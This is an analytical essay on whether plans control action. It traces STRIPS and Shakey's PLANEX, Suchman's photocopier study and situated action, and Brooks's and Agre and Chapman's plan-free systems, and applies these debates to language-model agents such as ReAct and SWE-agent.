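# Plans as resources or as programs: the situated-action and reactive-robotics critiques applied to language-model agents

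## Plans, planners and language-model agents

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal, and a classical planner is a program that searches for such a sequence before the agent acts. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote a planner called STRIPS to direct a mobile robot, and for many years much planning research used its way of describing actions. This approach suggests that intelligent behavior begins with thinking, which produces a plan. The plan then determines what the agent does, step by step, as a program determines what a computer does.

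Several critics rejected that view in the 1980s. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use a plan as one resource among others when responding to circumstances. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman, built systems that acted without planning ahead.

Language-model agents are a new case for this dispute. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly calls software tools, reads the results and chooses the next action. It often writes a plan in plain English and then picks its actions one at a time, but usually nothing forces it to follow the plan. This resembles Suchman's account of plans as resources, though whether it fits that account depends on how both kinds of system work.

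### The classical plan

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) represents each state of the world as a set of logical statements, such as the statement that the robot is in a certain room. A goal is also a statement, and a state satisfies it if a theorem prover can derive it from that state's statements. Each action is represented by an operator with preconditions and effects. The preconditions must hold before the action is possible, and the effects are a list of statements to delete from the description of the world and a list of statements to add to it.

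Anything on neither list stays the same. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, for example that boxes stay put when the robot drives across the room. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. The STRIPS convention saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that nothing changes except what the operator lists.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example in which a robot is in room R1 and a box, BOX1, is in room R2. Door D1 connects R1 with R2, and door D2 connects R2 with a third room, R3. Doors work in both directions. The goal is to get some box into R1. The planner has two operators.

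| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, r1, r2): go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | Robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot's old location | Robot in r2 |
| PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2): push object b through door d from room r1 to room r2 | b in r1; robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Old locations of robot and b | Robot in r2; b in r2 |

The lower-case letters are blanks for the planner to fill. STRIPS starts from the goal. It cannot prove that a box is in R1, so it searches for an operator that would add that statement, and finds PUSHTHRU with BOX1 as the object and R1 as the destination. This push requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, with a door leading from there to R1. The box is in R2 and D1 leads to R1, so the only unmet condition is that the robot must be in R2, which becomes a subgoal.

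GOTHRU would achieve the subgoal, and its own preconditions already hold. STRIPS therefore applies GOTHRU to the description, deleting "robot in R1" and adding "robot in R2". In the resulting state the preconditions of PUSHTHRU hold too. Applying it puts robot and box in R1, the goal follows, and the plan is complete:

    GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
    PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

The robot has not moved yet. Nilsson and Fikes kept operators, which transform descriptions, separate from the routines that move the robot. The example is unusually easy, since typically more than one operator is relevant at a given point and the search branches into a tree. Fikes and colleagues tested the system in an environment with seven rooms and eight doors, where a description took about 160 axioms.

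### How Shakey checked its plans

The robot, Shakey, was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. A computer steered it by radio. SRI worked on it from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), reprinted from the project's reports, describes software with several levels. STRIPS assembled plans from routines such as "go to" and "push", each of which could correct some errors, and a program called PLANEX supervised the execution of the plans.

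Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, wanted an executor that would drop steps made unnecessary by new information, and that would notice when a step had failed and either repeat it or call for a new plan. PLANEX therefore did not simply run down the list of steps from top to bottom.

His method relies on the proofs that STRIPS constructs while planning. For a plan of n steps, PLANEX extracts n + 1 sets of statements, called kernels. The last kernel, Kₙ₊₁, contains the statements that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel Kᵢ contains the statements that step i needs, plus those in Kᵢ₊₁ that step i does not make true. If Kᵢ is true and the actions have their described effects, steps i to n will reach the goal. Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels, beginning with the last. If the last kernel is true, the task is over. Otherwise, PLANEX finds the highest-numbered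 true kernel Kᵢ and executes step i. If no kernel is true, it returns the problem to STRIPS.

In the box example, K₃ requires BOX1 to be in R1, K₂ requires the robot and the box to be together in R2, and K₁ requires the robot to be in R1 and the box in R2. If the push fails and leaves both in R2, K₂ is still true and PLANEX tries the push again. If a colleague has already carried the box into R1 and the robot's model includes this change, K₃ is true and the robot does nothing. If the colleague has taken the box to R3, no kernel is true and STRIPS must make a new plan.

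Fikes traced a harder case on paper, in which the robot has to push three boxes together and its model of the rooms is wrong in three ways. The robot bumps into a box that is missing from the model, records it, and repeats the step by another route. It then finds that the box it was heading for is already next to its neighbor, so PLANEX omits a push. Next it finds a closed door that the model shows as open. No kernel is true any longer, so STRIPS supplies a five-step detour through another room. PLANEX then returns to the original plan and completes its final step.

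That run was only anticipated, but the team later carried out and filmed similar experiments, and Nilsson reprinted a plan for them. In one experiment, the team put a box in front of a door on Shakey's route. The plan had blanks for rooms and doors, so PLANEX could fill them in differently and send the robot through another room without new planning.

PLANEX tested statements in the robot's model, so it could react only to changes that the sensing routines had already entered there. The designers also made sensing easy by painting the boxes in uniform colors and building into the model the assumption that unknown objects could turn up in only one room. Shakey was flexible within those limits, but the plan still controlled it in a fairly strict sense, because PLANEX's rule used the kernels and the current model to determine the next step, including any skips or repeats.

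### The language-model agent

The loop that language-model agents use goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its choice depends on the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The language model serves as the policy π(aₜ | cₜ), the rule for choosing an action given the context. An action might be a search query or a command in a text game. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that the agent can also write a "thought". A thought joins the context, where it can influence every later choice, but it has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation. Thoughts can set out a plan, note progress, or change the plan when a result is unexpected.

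Given Shakey's task, such an agent might write that it will go through D1 and push the box back. It would then call a tool that moves the robot. If the tool returns a message that the door is closed, the message is added to the context and the model produces its next action from the whole text. The written plan has no kernels, so unless someone adds a separate check, only the model's reading of the context determines whether the plan still applies.

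The thoughts' contribution to the original experimental results is disputed. Adding thoughts to actions raised the accuracy of the language model PaLM-540B only slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on the fact-checking set FEVER. Yao and colleagues also reported success rates 34 and 10 percentage points above imitation and reinforcement learning methods on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop, respectively. But those comparisons were between a very large pretrained model and systems that had learned from the tasks themselves, so they provide little evidence about the value of written plans.

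*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task at hand. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, neither the interleaving of thoughts with actions nor the specific content of the thoughts explained the results, and changes as slight as substituting synonyms in the examples could hurt performance. Both studies used models that are now old, and their dispute is about why a prompting method worked. The loop itself is still in use. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe programming agents as working in the same cycle of reasoning, action and observation.

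These agents get plans in several ways. Developers often put one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the task. Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a code-repair scaffold (the ordinary software that runs the loop around a model). Its default plan instructs the model to navigate to the likely location of a bug, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They call this plan "advisory" because nothing forces the model to follow it. The model may also write its own plan in prose, as in ReAct.

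A task list is more structured. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one version of the list tool replaces the entire list at each call, while a newer set of tools adds single items, updates their status and lets the model read the list back. According to Anthropic's Chinese-language documentation page *追蹤待辦事項* ("Tracking to-do items"), these tools are now on by default only for older models, because newer ones can keep track of multi-step work without a written list. This is Anthropic's own judgment of its models, but if it is right, the absence of a stated plan is poor evidence that an agent has lost track of its task.

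Finally, the user may have to approve a plan before work begins. Anthropic offers a "plan mode" in which Claude cannot edit files until an engineer accepts the plan. A sample plan for a web portal lists the files to change, gives three steps in order, includes a warning that another service limits the rate of requests, and specifies the tests that will show success. The warning and the tests serve some of the same purposes as preconditions and goals in STRIPS, but they are written in prose that someone or something has to interpret. The lock on editing controls when work may start, unlike plan enforcement, in which scaffold code dispatches the steps in order.

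### Three claims about plans and action

The critics make at least three claims, and evidence for one may not affect the others, so their case need not be accepted or rejected as a whole.

The claim about control is that plans do not determine what an agent does, as Suchman held of people. The claim is hard to test because it allows a plan to have a great deal of influence, provided that the agent's response to circumstances also shapes each action. Better performance with a good plan does not refute it, since a useful resource would have the same effect. Departures from the listed steps do not confirm it either, because Shakey skipped and repeated steps under the control of a plan. A more informative experiment would change either the plan or the circumstances while keeping the other fixed, which would show which one the actions follow.

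The claim about design is that plans *should not* control action, because machines work better without such control. Brooks's robots and Pengi, Agre and Chapman's program for playing a video game, are part of the case for this claim. Someone could agree that plans controlled Shakey and still consider that a bad way to build a robot. Liu and colleagues hold roughly the reverse combination of views. They describe the plans in agents' prompts as advisory, which fits the claim about control, but they want developers to train models to follow such instructions more reliably. Only comparisons of performance can settle the claim about design, and the answer could easily differ between SRI's tidy rooms and a busier place.

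According to the claim about accounts, people who describe an action as the execution of a plan compose part of that description afterwards. This could be true even of an agent that a plan controlled completely. A language-model agent has a trajectory, the full record of its actions and observations, so an observer can see whether a plan appeared before the work or only in the closing summary. The order of the text is not conclusive, though. Human annotators made the examples for ReAct by typing their thoughts on top of the actions they had taken, so the model may have been imitating commentary as much as planning.

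Researchers add some structure of their own when they classify what an agent did. For SWE-agent's default plan, Liu and colleagues label a newly written test as reproduction if the agent runs it before any edit to the application code, and as validation if the agent runs it after the patch. The rule is reasonable, but the same command can receive either label, so some of the apparent progress from reproduction through patching to validation comes from the rule.

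## Observing people at work: Suchman's photocopier study

The best-known evidence against the planning view comes from people learning to use a photocopier. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) traces the study to users' complaints that a large Xerox copier was "too complicated", which puzzled the designers because even an elaborate copier is a fairly simple machine. She spent about 20 hours in offices watching people who were new to it. They were visibly confused, and she was confused too, so she concluded that she would need video recordings to work out why. Her report on the recordings became a book of the same title in 1987.

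The copier in the video study had an "expert help system", a program meant to guide beginners through each job. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, describes the thinking at Xerox that if users could not understand a machine, engineers could design one that understood its users, reduced their problem to a goal, and developed a plan for reaching it. The classical view of plans thus became a theory about the copier's users.

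### How the help system followed its users

The user first answered questions on a video display, such as whether the original was bound and how many copies she wanted. The system used the answers to select a stored plan, which it presented as a series of displays with instructions. Each display ended with an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next display. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the stored plan, so they treated each detected action as a sign of how far the user had got.

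For a bound document, the steps were to set the control panel, raise the document handler, put the page on the glass and close the document cover, make the copier ready, press Start, and complete the printing. The system began with the last step and checked its requirements. If one was unmet, it went back to the step that would meet it. PLANEX had scanned its kernels in a similar way. Its designer, Richard Fikes, is among the colleagues Suchman thanks for discussions.

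This backward check gave the system some flexibility. Two users discovered that their original was larger than standard paper and started the job again with a reduced image. The document cover was still closed from the first attempt, so the system skipped the instructions for placing the page and went straight to Start. It relied only on the closed cover, since it had no record of the first attempt and no sensor to detect a page on the glass.

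Copying also seems well suited to a stored plan. A copier can do only a few things, which limits what its users can want from it, and the machine enforces part of the order of the steps. The designers could specify what counted as an adequate result for each step.

### Who the users were and what the video recorded

All the participants were using the help system for the first time. Suchman wanted beginners because the designers had meant the machine to explain itself to anybody, and because practiced users no longer show the work that goes into understanding it. She chose tasks she had seen cause trouble in offices, then left the users alone. In her account of the method, she does not give the number of participants or recorded sessions. The printed excerpts carry eight tape numbers, but in two cases the same dialogue appears under two numbers, so they may come from only six tapes.

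Some participants worked in pairs, which Suchman encouraged but did not require. Two people who share a job that either could do alone have to tell each other what they think is happening, what they have done and what remains. The camera records this talk, so the researcher gets a commentary without asking anyone to think aloud.

Suchman set out each transcript in four columns: what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the copier displayed or did, and the designers' rationale for that response. Only the detectable actions and the copier's responses passed between user and machine. She could find where a misunderstanding began by comparing them with the users' talk and the designers' rationale.

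Suchman did not use a coding scheme, because it would have fixed in advance what counted as an action. She discusses a detective who follows a shopper and writes down every purchase. The list records what the shopper bought, but not how the shopper found the goods or chose between brands. The labels Liu and colleagues gave to SWE-agent's tests are the kind of coding scheme she wanted to avoid.

### A garden path, step by step

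Two users wanted four copies of a three-page unbound document. They should have followed the displayed instruction to put all three pages into the document handler, which would have fed them through automatically. The table uses Suchman's columns to show what happened next. Each row gives an action and the display that came after it.

| Not detectable by the copier | Detectable by the copier | Next display | Design rationale |
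|---|---|---|---|
| The users have two more pages to copy | They put page 1 in the handler | Press Start to make four copies | Originals loaded, ready to print |
| One user looks around the machine for a Start button, and the other points to it on the display | They select Start | The copies have been made; remove the originals | Job complete |
| "So it made four of the first?" | They take page 1 out | Remove the copies from the output tray | Originals removed, copies remaining |
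| "Does it say to put it in yet?" | They put page 2 in | Remove the originals | An original is in the handler |

The users mistakenly loaded only the first page. Older copiers took pages one at a time, and the users seem to have assumed that this one did too. Suchman found no evidence that they had consulted the instruction to load everything. The sensor detected a document in the handler, which met the plan's requirement, so the system moved on to the Start instruction. The users took the new instruction as confirmation that they had done the previous step correctly, much as they would have if a human teacher had moved on.

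The question "So it made four of the first?" would have alerted any helper who knew the copier, but the machine could not detect speech. The user looked at the display for an answer. The message there, that the copies had been made, was true of four copies of page 1 and would also have been true of a finished job, so she said "Okay" and carried on.

She then put in page 2 before any instruction to do so had appeared, thinking she was starting a second round. The system kept no history, so it treated any document in the handler after printing as an original that the user still had to remove, and it displayed the earlier instruction again. She thought this referred to the page she had just exchanged, and answered that she had moved the original and put in "the second copy". She now expected the copier to act, but the program could not continue until she emptied the handler.

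Suchman calls this type of breakdown a *garden path*. The user makes a mistake, but its detectable effect fits the plan, so it goes unnoticed. By the time anyone notices the trouble, its source may be difficult or impossible to reconstruct.

### False alarms and loops

In a *false alarm*, the user has made no mistake but sees what looks like evidence of one. Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so the plan began with making one unbound master copy. An early display had explained this, but the pair evidently had not taken it in. When a single sheet came out, one of them said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one."

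The other asked, "What do we do then?", wanting a way to correct the fault. The display showed the next step of the procedure, opening the cover and removing the original, because the program had detected no error. Later the pair thought the copier would produce the other four copies by itself. They waited 11 seconds, then decided they probably had to repeat the whole procedure five times.

A different problem appears on at least three tapes. The displayed instruction was to close the "document cover", but the users closed the entire Bound Document Aid, the unit that contained it. This returned the copier to an earlier state, so it again displayed the instruction to open the unit. One pair initially took that as the next step. Another concluded that the copier was "supposed to do it by itself". Teachers seldom repeat an instruction word for word after a pupil misunderstands it, and when they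 do, the repetition signals that something needs correcting. The copier's repetition signaled only that it had returned to an earlier state.

The backward check that had worked well for the oversized original also failed in one case. A pair had finished their unbound master, found the pages of their copies in the wrong order, and wanted to make the copies again. Their job description still listed the original as bound, so the system prompted them to make a new master. They opened and closed the Bound Document Aid, hoping the copier would register the work as done, but it didn't. Suchman notes that this would have worked with the document cover. They eventually went back to the question of whether the document was bound and, with one of them saying "Not anymore," changed the answer to no.

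Better engineering could have prevented some of these breakdowns. Suchman concedes that a designer could easily imagine a test for whether the handler held more than one page. She replies that such a test is a substitute for listening to the users' talk, which tells an observer what they intend, and that other versions of the problem will be harder to test for. Her reply is reasonable, but it means that the size of the difficulty depends on how much a machine can perceive. A copier that could follow speech might have caught the garden path at the first question, even with the same stored plan.

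### Why plans are vague

*Planer og situert handling*, a Norwegian lecture note, reproduces the 1987 book's summary of the planning model, which is essentially the STRIPS scheme applied to people. Suchman proposed *situated action* instead, a term she chose to stress that what people do always depends on their physical and social situation.

Nobody can foresee every detail of that situation, so a plan made in advance has to be vague. Suchman considered this vagueness an advantage, because the actor can look at the situation when the time comes, whereas cognitive scientists saw it as a defect to correct by adding detail. She compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will see it, but the traveler still has to work out how the map corresponds to the terrain.

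Instructions are incomplete for a related reason, which Suchman explains through *indexicality*. The meaning of an indexical expression, such as "here", "now" or "I", depends on the occasion of its use. A dictionary gives the rule for using "here", but the place a speaker means depends on the situation. The user's question "Does it say to put it in yet?" contains four such words. The first "it" refers to the display, the second to page 2, and "in" to the handler, while "yet" places the question within a procedure that existed only in the user's understanding of the job.

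Suchman follows the ethnomethodologists, sociologists who study how people make sense of everyday activity, in extending this dependence to language generally. The only obvious indexical in "all of your originals" is "your", yet somebody has to connect "all" with these three sheets. The designers left that to the user, and the program accepted whatever she put in the handler as "all". Adding words does not remove the problem, because they need interpreting too. Similarly, the plan in SWE-agent's prompt leaves the language model to work out what reproducing the bug would involve in the code at hand.

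Suchman's 1987 book uses the example of a canoeist to explain what plans are for, in a passage Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*. Before running a series of rapids, the canoeist plans a route from above the falls, perhaps to keep left, pass between two rocks and then work back to the right. Once in the water, she has to respond to the current and relies on her skill in handling the canoe. The plan is meant to get her into the best position to use that skill.

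The canoeist may abandon the details of her plan and still go left because she planned to, so someone could predict fairly well from the plan which side of the river she will take. The example is therefore good evidence that plans don't control every stroke, but it does much less to show that they don't control the general route. Suchman's stated target was the stronger view that plans prescribe action at any level of detail one might imagine.

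### Plans as explanations afterwards

People also use plans to account for what they have done. When an action succeeds, they can describe it with the instructions they were following, leaving out whatever the instructions omit. Suchman takes an example from Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes, who observed third-grade science experiments. The class had two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the children began to prefer the "lucky" pan. An adult describing the same experiments would leave out the choice of pan as irrelevant, but the children had not yet learned which parts of the action belonged in the account.

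An experiment by Harold Garfinkel, the leading ethnomethodologist, gives a more extreme case. Students asked a counselor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counselor answered at random. The students found sensible advice in the answers. If an answer contradicted an earlier one, they might decide that the counselor had learned more in the meantime, or reinterpret the earlier answer to fit.

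Garfinkel's result shows that people can find a consistent purpose in a sequence of replies that has none. A coherent story about an action is therefore poor evidence that a plan produced it, and the claim about accounts depends only on this point. The result does not show that purposes are generally absent, or that explanations given after the fact are generally wrong.

### What the recordings can and cannot show

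The transcripts are strong evidence about how the interactions were organized, because they show what each user could see, what the copier could detect and in what order things happened. Other researchers can examine the same record and dispute Suchman's reading of it. Her explanation of the garden-path case is nearly complete, since the sensor's reading, the state of the handler and the wording of the displays account for each of the copier's responses.

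They are weaker evidence about what went on in the users' heads. Partners talk to work together as well as to report what they think, a complication that Suchman mentions but deliberately sets aside. The user who put in page 2 without waiting for an instruction may well have been following her own plan to copy the document one page at a time. If so, the episode shows that the *machine's* plan did not control her, which is a much weaker finding than that no plan controlled her. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon later replied to the situated-action school that symbolic models of the mind can accommodate this kind of responsiveness.

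The study also cannot show how often such breakdowns happen. Duguid writes that the interactions Suchman studied "rarely went according to plan", but Suchman's report gives no rate of success or failure. She chose beginners and difficult tasks to make problems visible, so even a complete count would have overstated how often they occur in ordinary use.

The study also did not compare the help system with a human teacher. For that comparison, Suchman draws on other work, including Julie Burke's 1982 research on people receiving instructions for assembling a toy water pump. Burke found that the opportunity to interact mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Teachers who were face to face with a learner began with minimal descriptions and watched for signs that the learner needed more. Teachers giving instructions on audiotape tended to describe too much, apparently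 to anticipate every difficulty. These findings support Suchman's diagnosis of the copier, but they concern how people give instructions and don't show how the learner's own plans work.

Suchman says in her preface that she was already committed to the situated account when she examined the planning model. Her recordings are probably best read as a detailed elaboration of that account, since no outcome at the copier would have counted against it. Even if the users had followed every display without difficulty, she could have said, correctly, that they had to interpret the instructions as they went.

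### Suchman's later clarifications

Suchman's 1985 preface opens by contrasting two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, while a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out with only an objective and steers by the wind, waves and stars. Suchman concluded that all situated action, "however planned or unplanned", is essentially Trukese. The contrast may have encouraged a stronger reading than she intended, that planning is a kind of illusion or at least the opposite of situated action.

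The second edition of her book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), corrects that impression by treating planning as a situated activity. On this view, the European navigator drawing a course on a chart is acting in particular circumstances with particular materials, and so is an engineer writing a task list. How people produce a plan and what they later do with it matters more than the distinction between those who plan and those who improvise.

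Suchman makes a similar point in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*. She says that people certainly make plans and find them useful, but that they have to apply a plan to the circumstances they face, and the help system could not follow them just by assuming that they were carrying one out. This position is more moderate than the claim that plans are irrelevant to action, and it can be roughly tested against records of coding agents. It also leaves much unexplained. In 1985 she had written that people somehow direct their actions according to the significance they give to a particular context, and that how they do this was "the outstanding problem".

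## Building machines that act without plans: Brooks's robots and Pengi

Suchman's account left open how an agent could act sensibly without a plan that spells out each step. In the second half of the 1980s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to show how by building machines. If a robot with no plan can cross an office without hitting anything, then crossing an office does not require a plan. Watching people cannot establish this as firmly, because a person may have a plan that the observer cannot see. But the robot's success shows this only for the tasks it can do, and it doesn't show that people do them the same way.

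### Layers instead of a chain

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that the dominant view in the mid-1980s divided a mobile robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, as in Shakey. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, objected that these parts form a chain, so the robot can do nothing until its builders have made every part, and a later change to one part may force changes to its neighbors.

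Brooks divided the system by behavior instead, into eight levels of competence numbered from 0. At levels 0 to 2, the robot avoids contact with objects, wanders without hitting things, and explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it builds a map and plans routes, and at level 6 it forms and carries out plans to change the world. The original scheme thus included plans, but Brooks wanted to add them to a robot that already worked without them.

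Brooks built a complete control system for level 0, debugged it thoroughly, and never altered it again. The next layer could read data from the first and interfere with some of its signals, while the first continued to run. He called this a *subsumption architecture*, because each new layer can subsume the role of the layers below.

Each layer consists of small modules connected by wires. A module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Each input line holds only the latest message, so messages can get lost. The modules share no memory, and no central module controls them.

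A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It can *inhibit* a module's output, which blocks any message on that line for a set time. It can also *suppress* a module's input, which replaces the usual messages with the higher layer's own. The receiving module treats these like any other input. If the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's messages get through again. Brooks considered this a source of robustness, since if an upper layer was slow or faulty, the robot would still behave sensibly, though more simply.

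### Allen: avoid, wander, explore

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its lowest layer treated every object that the sonars detected as a source of repulsion. If object i is at distance dᵢ in the direction of the unit vector uᵢ, the total force on the robot is

F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢⁿ

The 1985 design used n = 5, which gives close objects a very strong effect and distant ones almost none. Brooks's 1990 review, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, gives an inverse square, n = 2. One module computed F, and another sent a command to the motors whenever F became large enough. A third module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away.

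The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, one module generated a new heading, and an "avoid" module added that heading to F as if it were another force. If the heading pointed slightly to the left of a box, the sum pointed further left. The resulting command suppressed the lowest layer's simpler command at the input to the motors. The emergency stop still worked as before.

The third layer was for exploring. It took a goal, such as a distant place, and sent the avoid module a heading toward it in place of the random headings. The avoid module could still bend this heading around obstacles, so the robot might not go where the third layer had directed it. The layer therefore measured how far the robot had moved and sent a new heading to correct its course.

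This is a small example of a goal that influences movement without fixing the path. But the layers were less independent than the general description suggests. Before starting a new movement toward a goal, the third layer halted the motors and cut several connections in the lower layers, so for about two seconds the robot could not avoid an approaching object.

The 1985 results came from a simulation with errors of up to 5% in turns and forward movements. The simulated robot wandered without hitting obstacles. With part of the third layer connected, it approximately reached two goals and then resumed wandering. Brooks had supplied the goals because the vision system meant to choose them was unfinished. By 1990 he was describing a physical Allen that used sonar to look for distant places.

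### Herbert and Genghis

Brooks's robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 24 slow processors, infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system for finding can-shaped objects, and 15 behaviors that controlled its arm. Each behavior took input from sensors and sent its output to a network that arbitrated between motor commands. The behaviors sent no messages to one another.

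The behaviors coordinated through their effects on the world. When the laser system found a can, it drove the robot until the arm was in front of the can, but it sent no signal to the arm. The arm behaviors monitored the wheels and began to move the arm once the wheels had stopped. Sensors on the hand located the can, and the arm moved until the can was between the fingers. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which triggered the grasp, and the arm retracted.

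No part of Herbert stored this sequence, although an observer could easily describe it as a plan with five or six steps. If a person put a can between the fingers, the hand still closed and the arm retracted. The drawback is that the arm would presumably also start to move if the wheels stopped for an irrelevant reason. Brooks's description of Herbert gives no success rate, so it shows that the method could work but not how reliably.

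Brooks's group applied the approach to walking in Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed one kilogram. Its first layers let it stand up, then walk without any sensing. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to rough ground and lift the legs over obstacles, an inclinometer to switch off the adaptation when appropriate, and whiskers to raise the feet in time to clear obstacles. The last layers used infrared sensors to detect people, so that Genghis walked only when somebody was present and then followed them. No part of the system kept a record of the robot's position or the arrangement of its legs. Brooks says his group added each ability without changing the existing network.

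### The world as its own model

Shakey's planner worked from a description of the world that could be wrong. Brooks argued that a robot can often do without such a description, because the world is "its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot needs to sense the right things often enough. Herbert's arm needed no record that the robot had reached the can, since it could check whether the wheels had stopped.

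Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" made this a general position. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, quotes its claim that intelligent behavior needs no explicit representation of the world or of the system's intentions. The title overstates what the robots showed. Müller points out that the states of Allen's circuits depend on the states of its sensors and so could count as representations. Brooks himself described forces as representing the sonar returns, and he later allowed partial models of the world.

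His robot Toto even built a map. When it recognized a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, one of its behaviors came to represent that landmark and formed links with the behaviors representing neighboring landmarks. When a person pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activation spread from the goal through these links and guided the robot at each landmark, though Toto never assembled a complete route.

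Müller concludes that Brooks was really arguing against central control, and this reading fits the robots better. A classical plan requires a central component that holds the sequence of steps and keeps track of the current one. Allen, Herbert and Toto have no such component, whether or not they use representations.

Brooks also argued from evolution that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move and react. It took more than three billion years to get from single cells to mammals, while humans appeared only about 2.5 million years ago. The argument is weak because the time evolution took to produce an ability is poor evidence of how hard that ability is to engineer. Brooks acknowledged that the same timeline could mean symbols were the key invention, since evolution moved quickly once they appeared.

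The argument may not require a robot. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that operating systems and databases are real-world environments too, and that experiments in them take less money and effort. A program there can check a file's current state instead of relying on an old description of it.

### How Pengi saw the game

Agre and Chapman built Pengi in 1987 to play Pengo, a commercial video game. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick a block, which then slides and kills any bee or penguin it hits.

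In *Situated Activity*, Spector uses a penguin's escape from a bee to contrast plans with what Agre and Chapman called routines. A plan might be to work out the direction away from the nearest bee, run that way until the penguin hits a wall, and kick through the wall. Two rules can have the same effect, one to run away if a bee is chasing the penguin and one to kick through a wall if the penguin runs into it. Neither rule mentions repetition, but the penguin will keep running and kicking as long as the bee chases it.

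Rules like these need a way to pick out the relevant bee. A classical program would give every bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and store facts about each. Pengi used *deictic representation*, which identifies a thing by its relation to the agent and to what the agent is doing. One of its entities was the-bee-I-am-chasing, which could be a different bee at different times, much as "here" refers to different places. A single rule about the-bee-I-am-chasing therefore covers every bee, and the program does not have to try each named bee in turn.

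Pengi found these entities with *visual routines*, an idea from Shimon Ullman's theory of human vision. A visual routine is a pattern of directed looking, such as checking whether another block lies between a certain block and a bee. Pengi looked for what its current activity required instead of building a full description of the screen. The results went into a central system made entirely of combinational logic, circuits whose output depends only on their present input.

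Several rules can propose different moves at once, for example when one bee is in a good position to be killed and another is about to attack. The design therefore needs arbitration, a way of choosing among the proposed moves. Pengi had to make this choice from moment to moment because no plan had ordered the moves beforehand.

### One moment of play

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) works through a situation in which the penguin cannot attack immediately. In the simplified version below, P is the penguin, B is a bee, and C and S are ice blocks.

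    . . . . . .
    . C . . . S
    . . . . . .
    P . . . B .

Blocks slide only along rows and columns, and neither block is in line with the bee. But if the penguin kicks C to the right, C will slide until it hits S and stop directly above the bee. A second kick will send it down onto the bee. Agre and Chapman call C the-projectile-cube and S the-stop-cube.

A planner could produce four steps: go to the left side of C, kick it, go to the top of C, and kick it again. While carrying them out, the executor would have to keep checking that the plan still applied, because the bee might move away or another bee might disturb the blocks.

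Pengi relied on three rules instead:

- If a block next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in the way, kick it.
- If such a block is near but not next to the penguin, move toward it.
- If no block is in line with a bee, but there is a projectile cube and a stop cube, go to the projectile cube in order to kick it at the stop cube.

At the start, only the third rule applies, so the penguin goes to the left side of C and kicks it. C stops above the bee, so the second rule applies and the penguin moves to the top of C. Now the first rule applies, and the penguin kicks. These are the same four actions as in the plan.

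The executor makes the final kick because it has reached step four, while Pengi makes it because it sees a block in line with a bee, regardless of the earlier moves. If the bee had wandered into the column below C before the first kick, the executor would have needed a new plan, but Pengi would have gone straight to the top of C and kicked it down. An observer who saw only the undisturbed game could not tell the two systems apart, so a record of successful actions is weak evidence about whether a plan controlled them.

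Pengi took account of the future, and Agre and Chapman complained that other researchers had misread them as denying this. The third rule applies only because the result of a kick can be predicted from the arrangement of blocks, but Pengi recognized the arrangement by looking and did not simulate the kick. The foresight came largely from the designers, who had thought through common situations and wired in responses.

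Agre and Chapman say that the partly finished program played "a pretty decent game" and sometimes combined its routines in useful ways they had not expected, but that it regularly did silly things in situations they had not wired it for. They give no scores. Pengi does not show whether such wiring could be extended to a much larger domain.

### Plans as programs and plans as communication

Agre and Chapman still thought plans could be useful. They expected that a harder version of Pengo would sometimes require Pengi to consult one. In a 1990 journal paper, they asked how an agent that can already improvise would use a plan.

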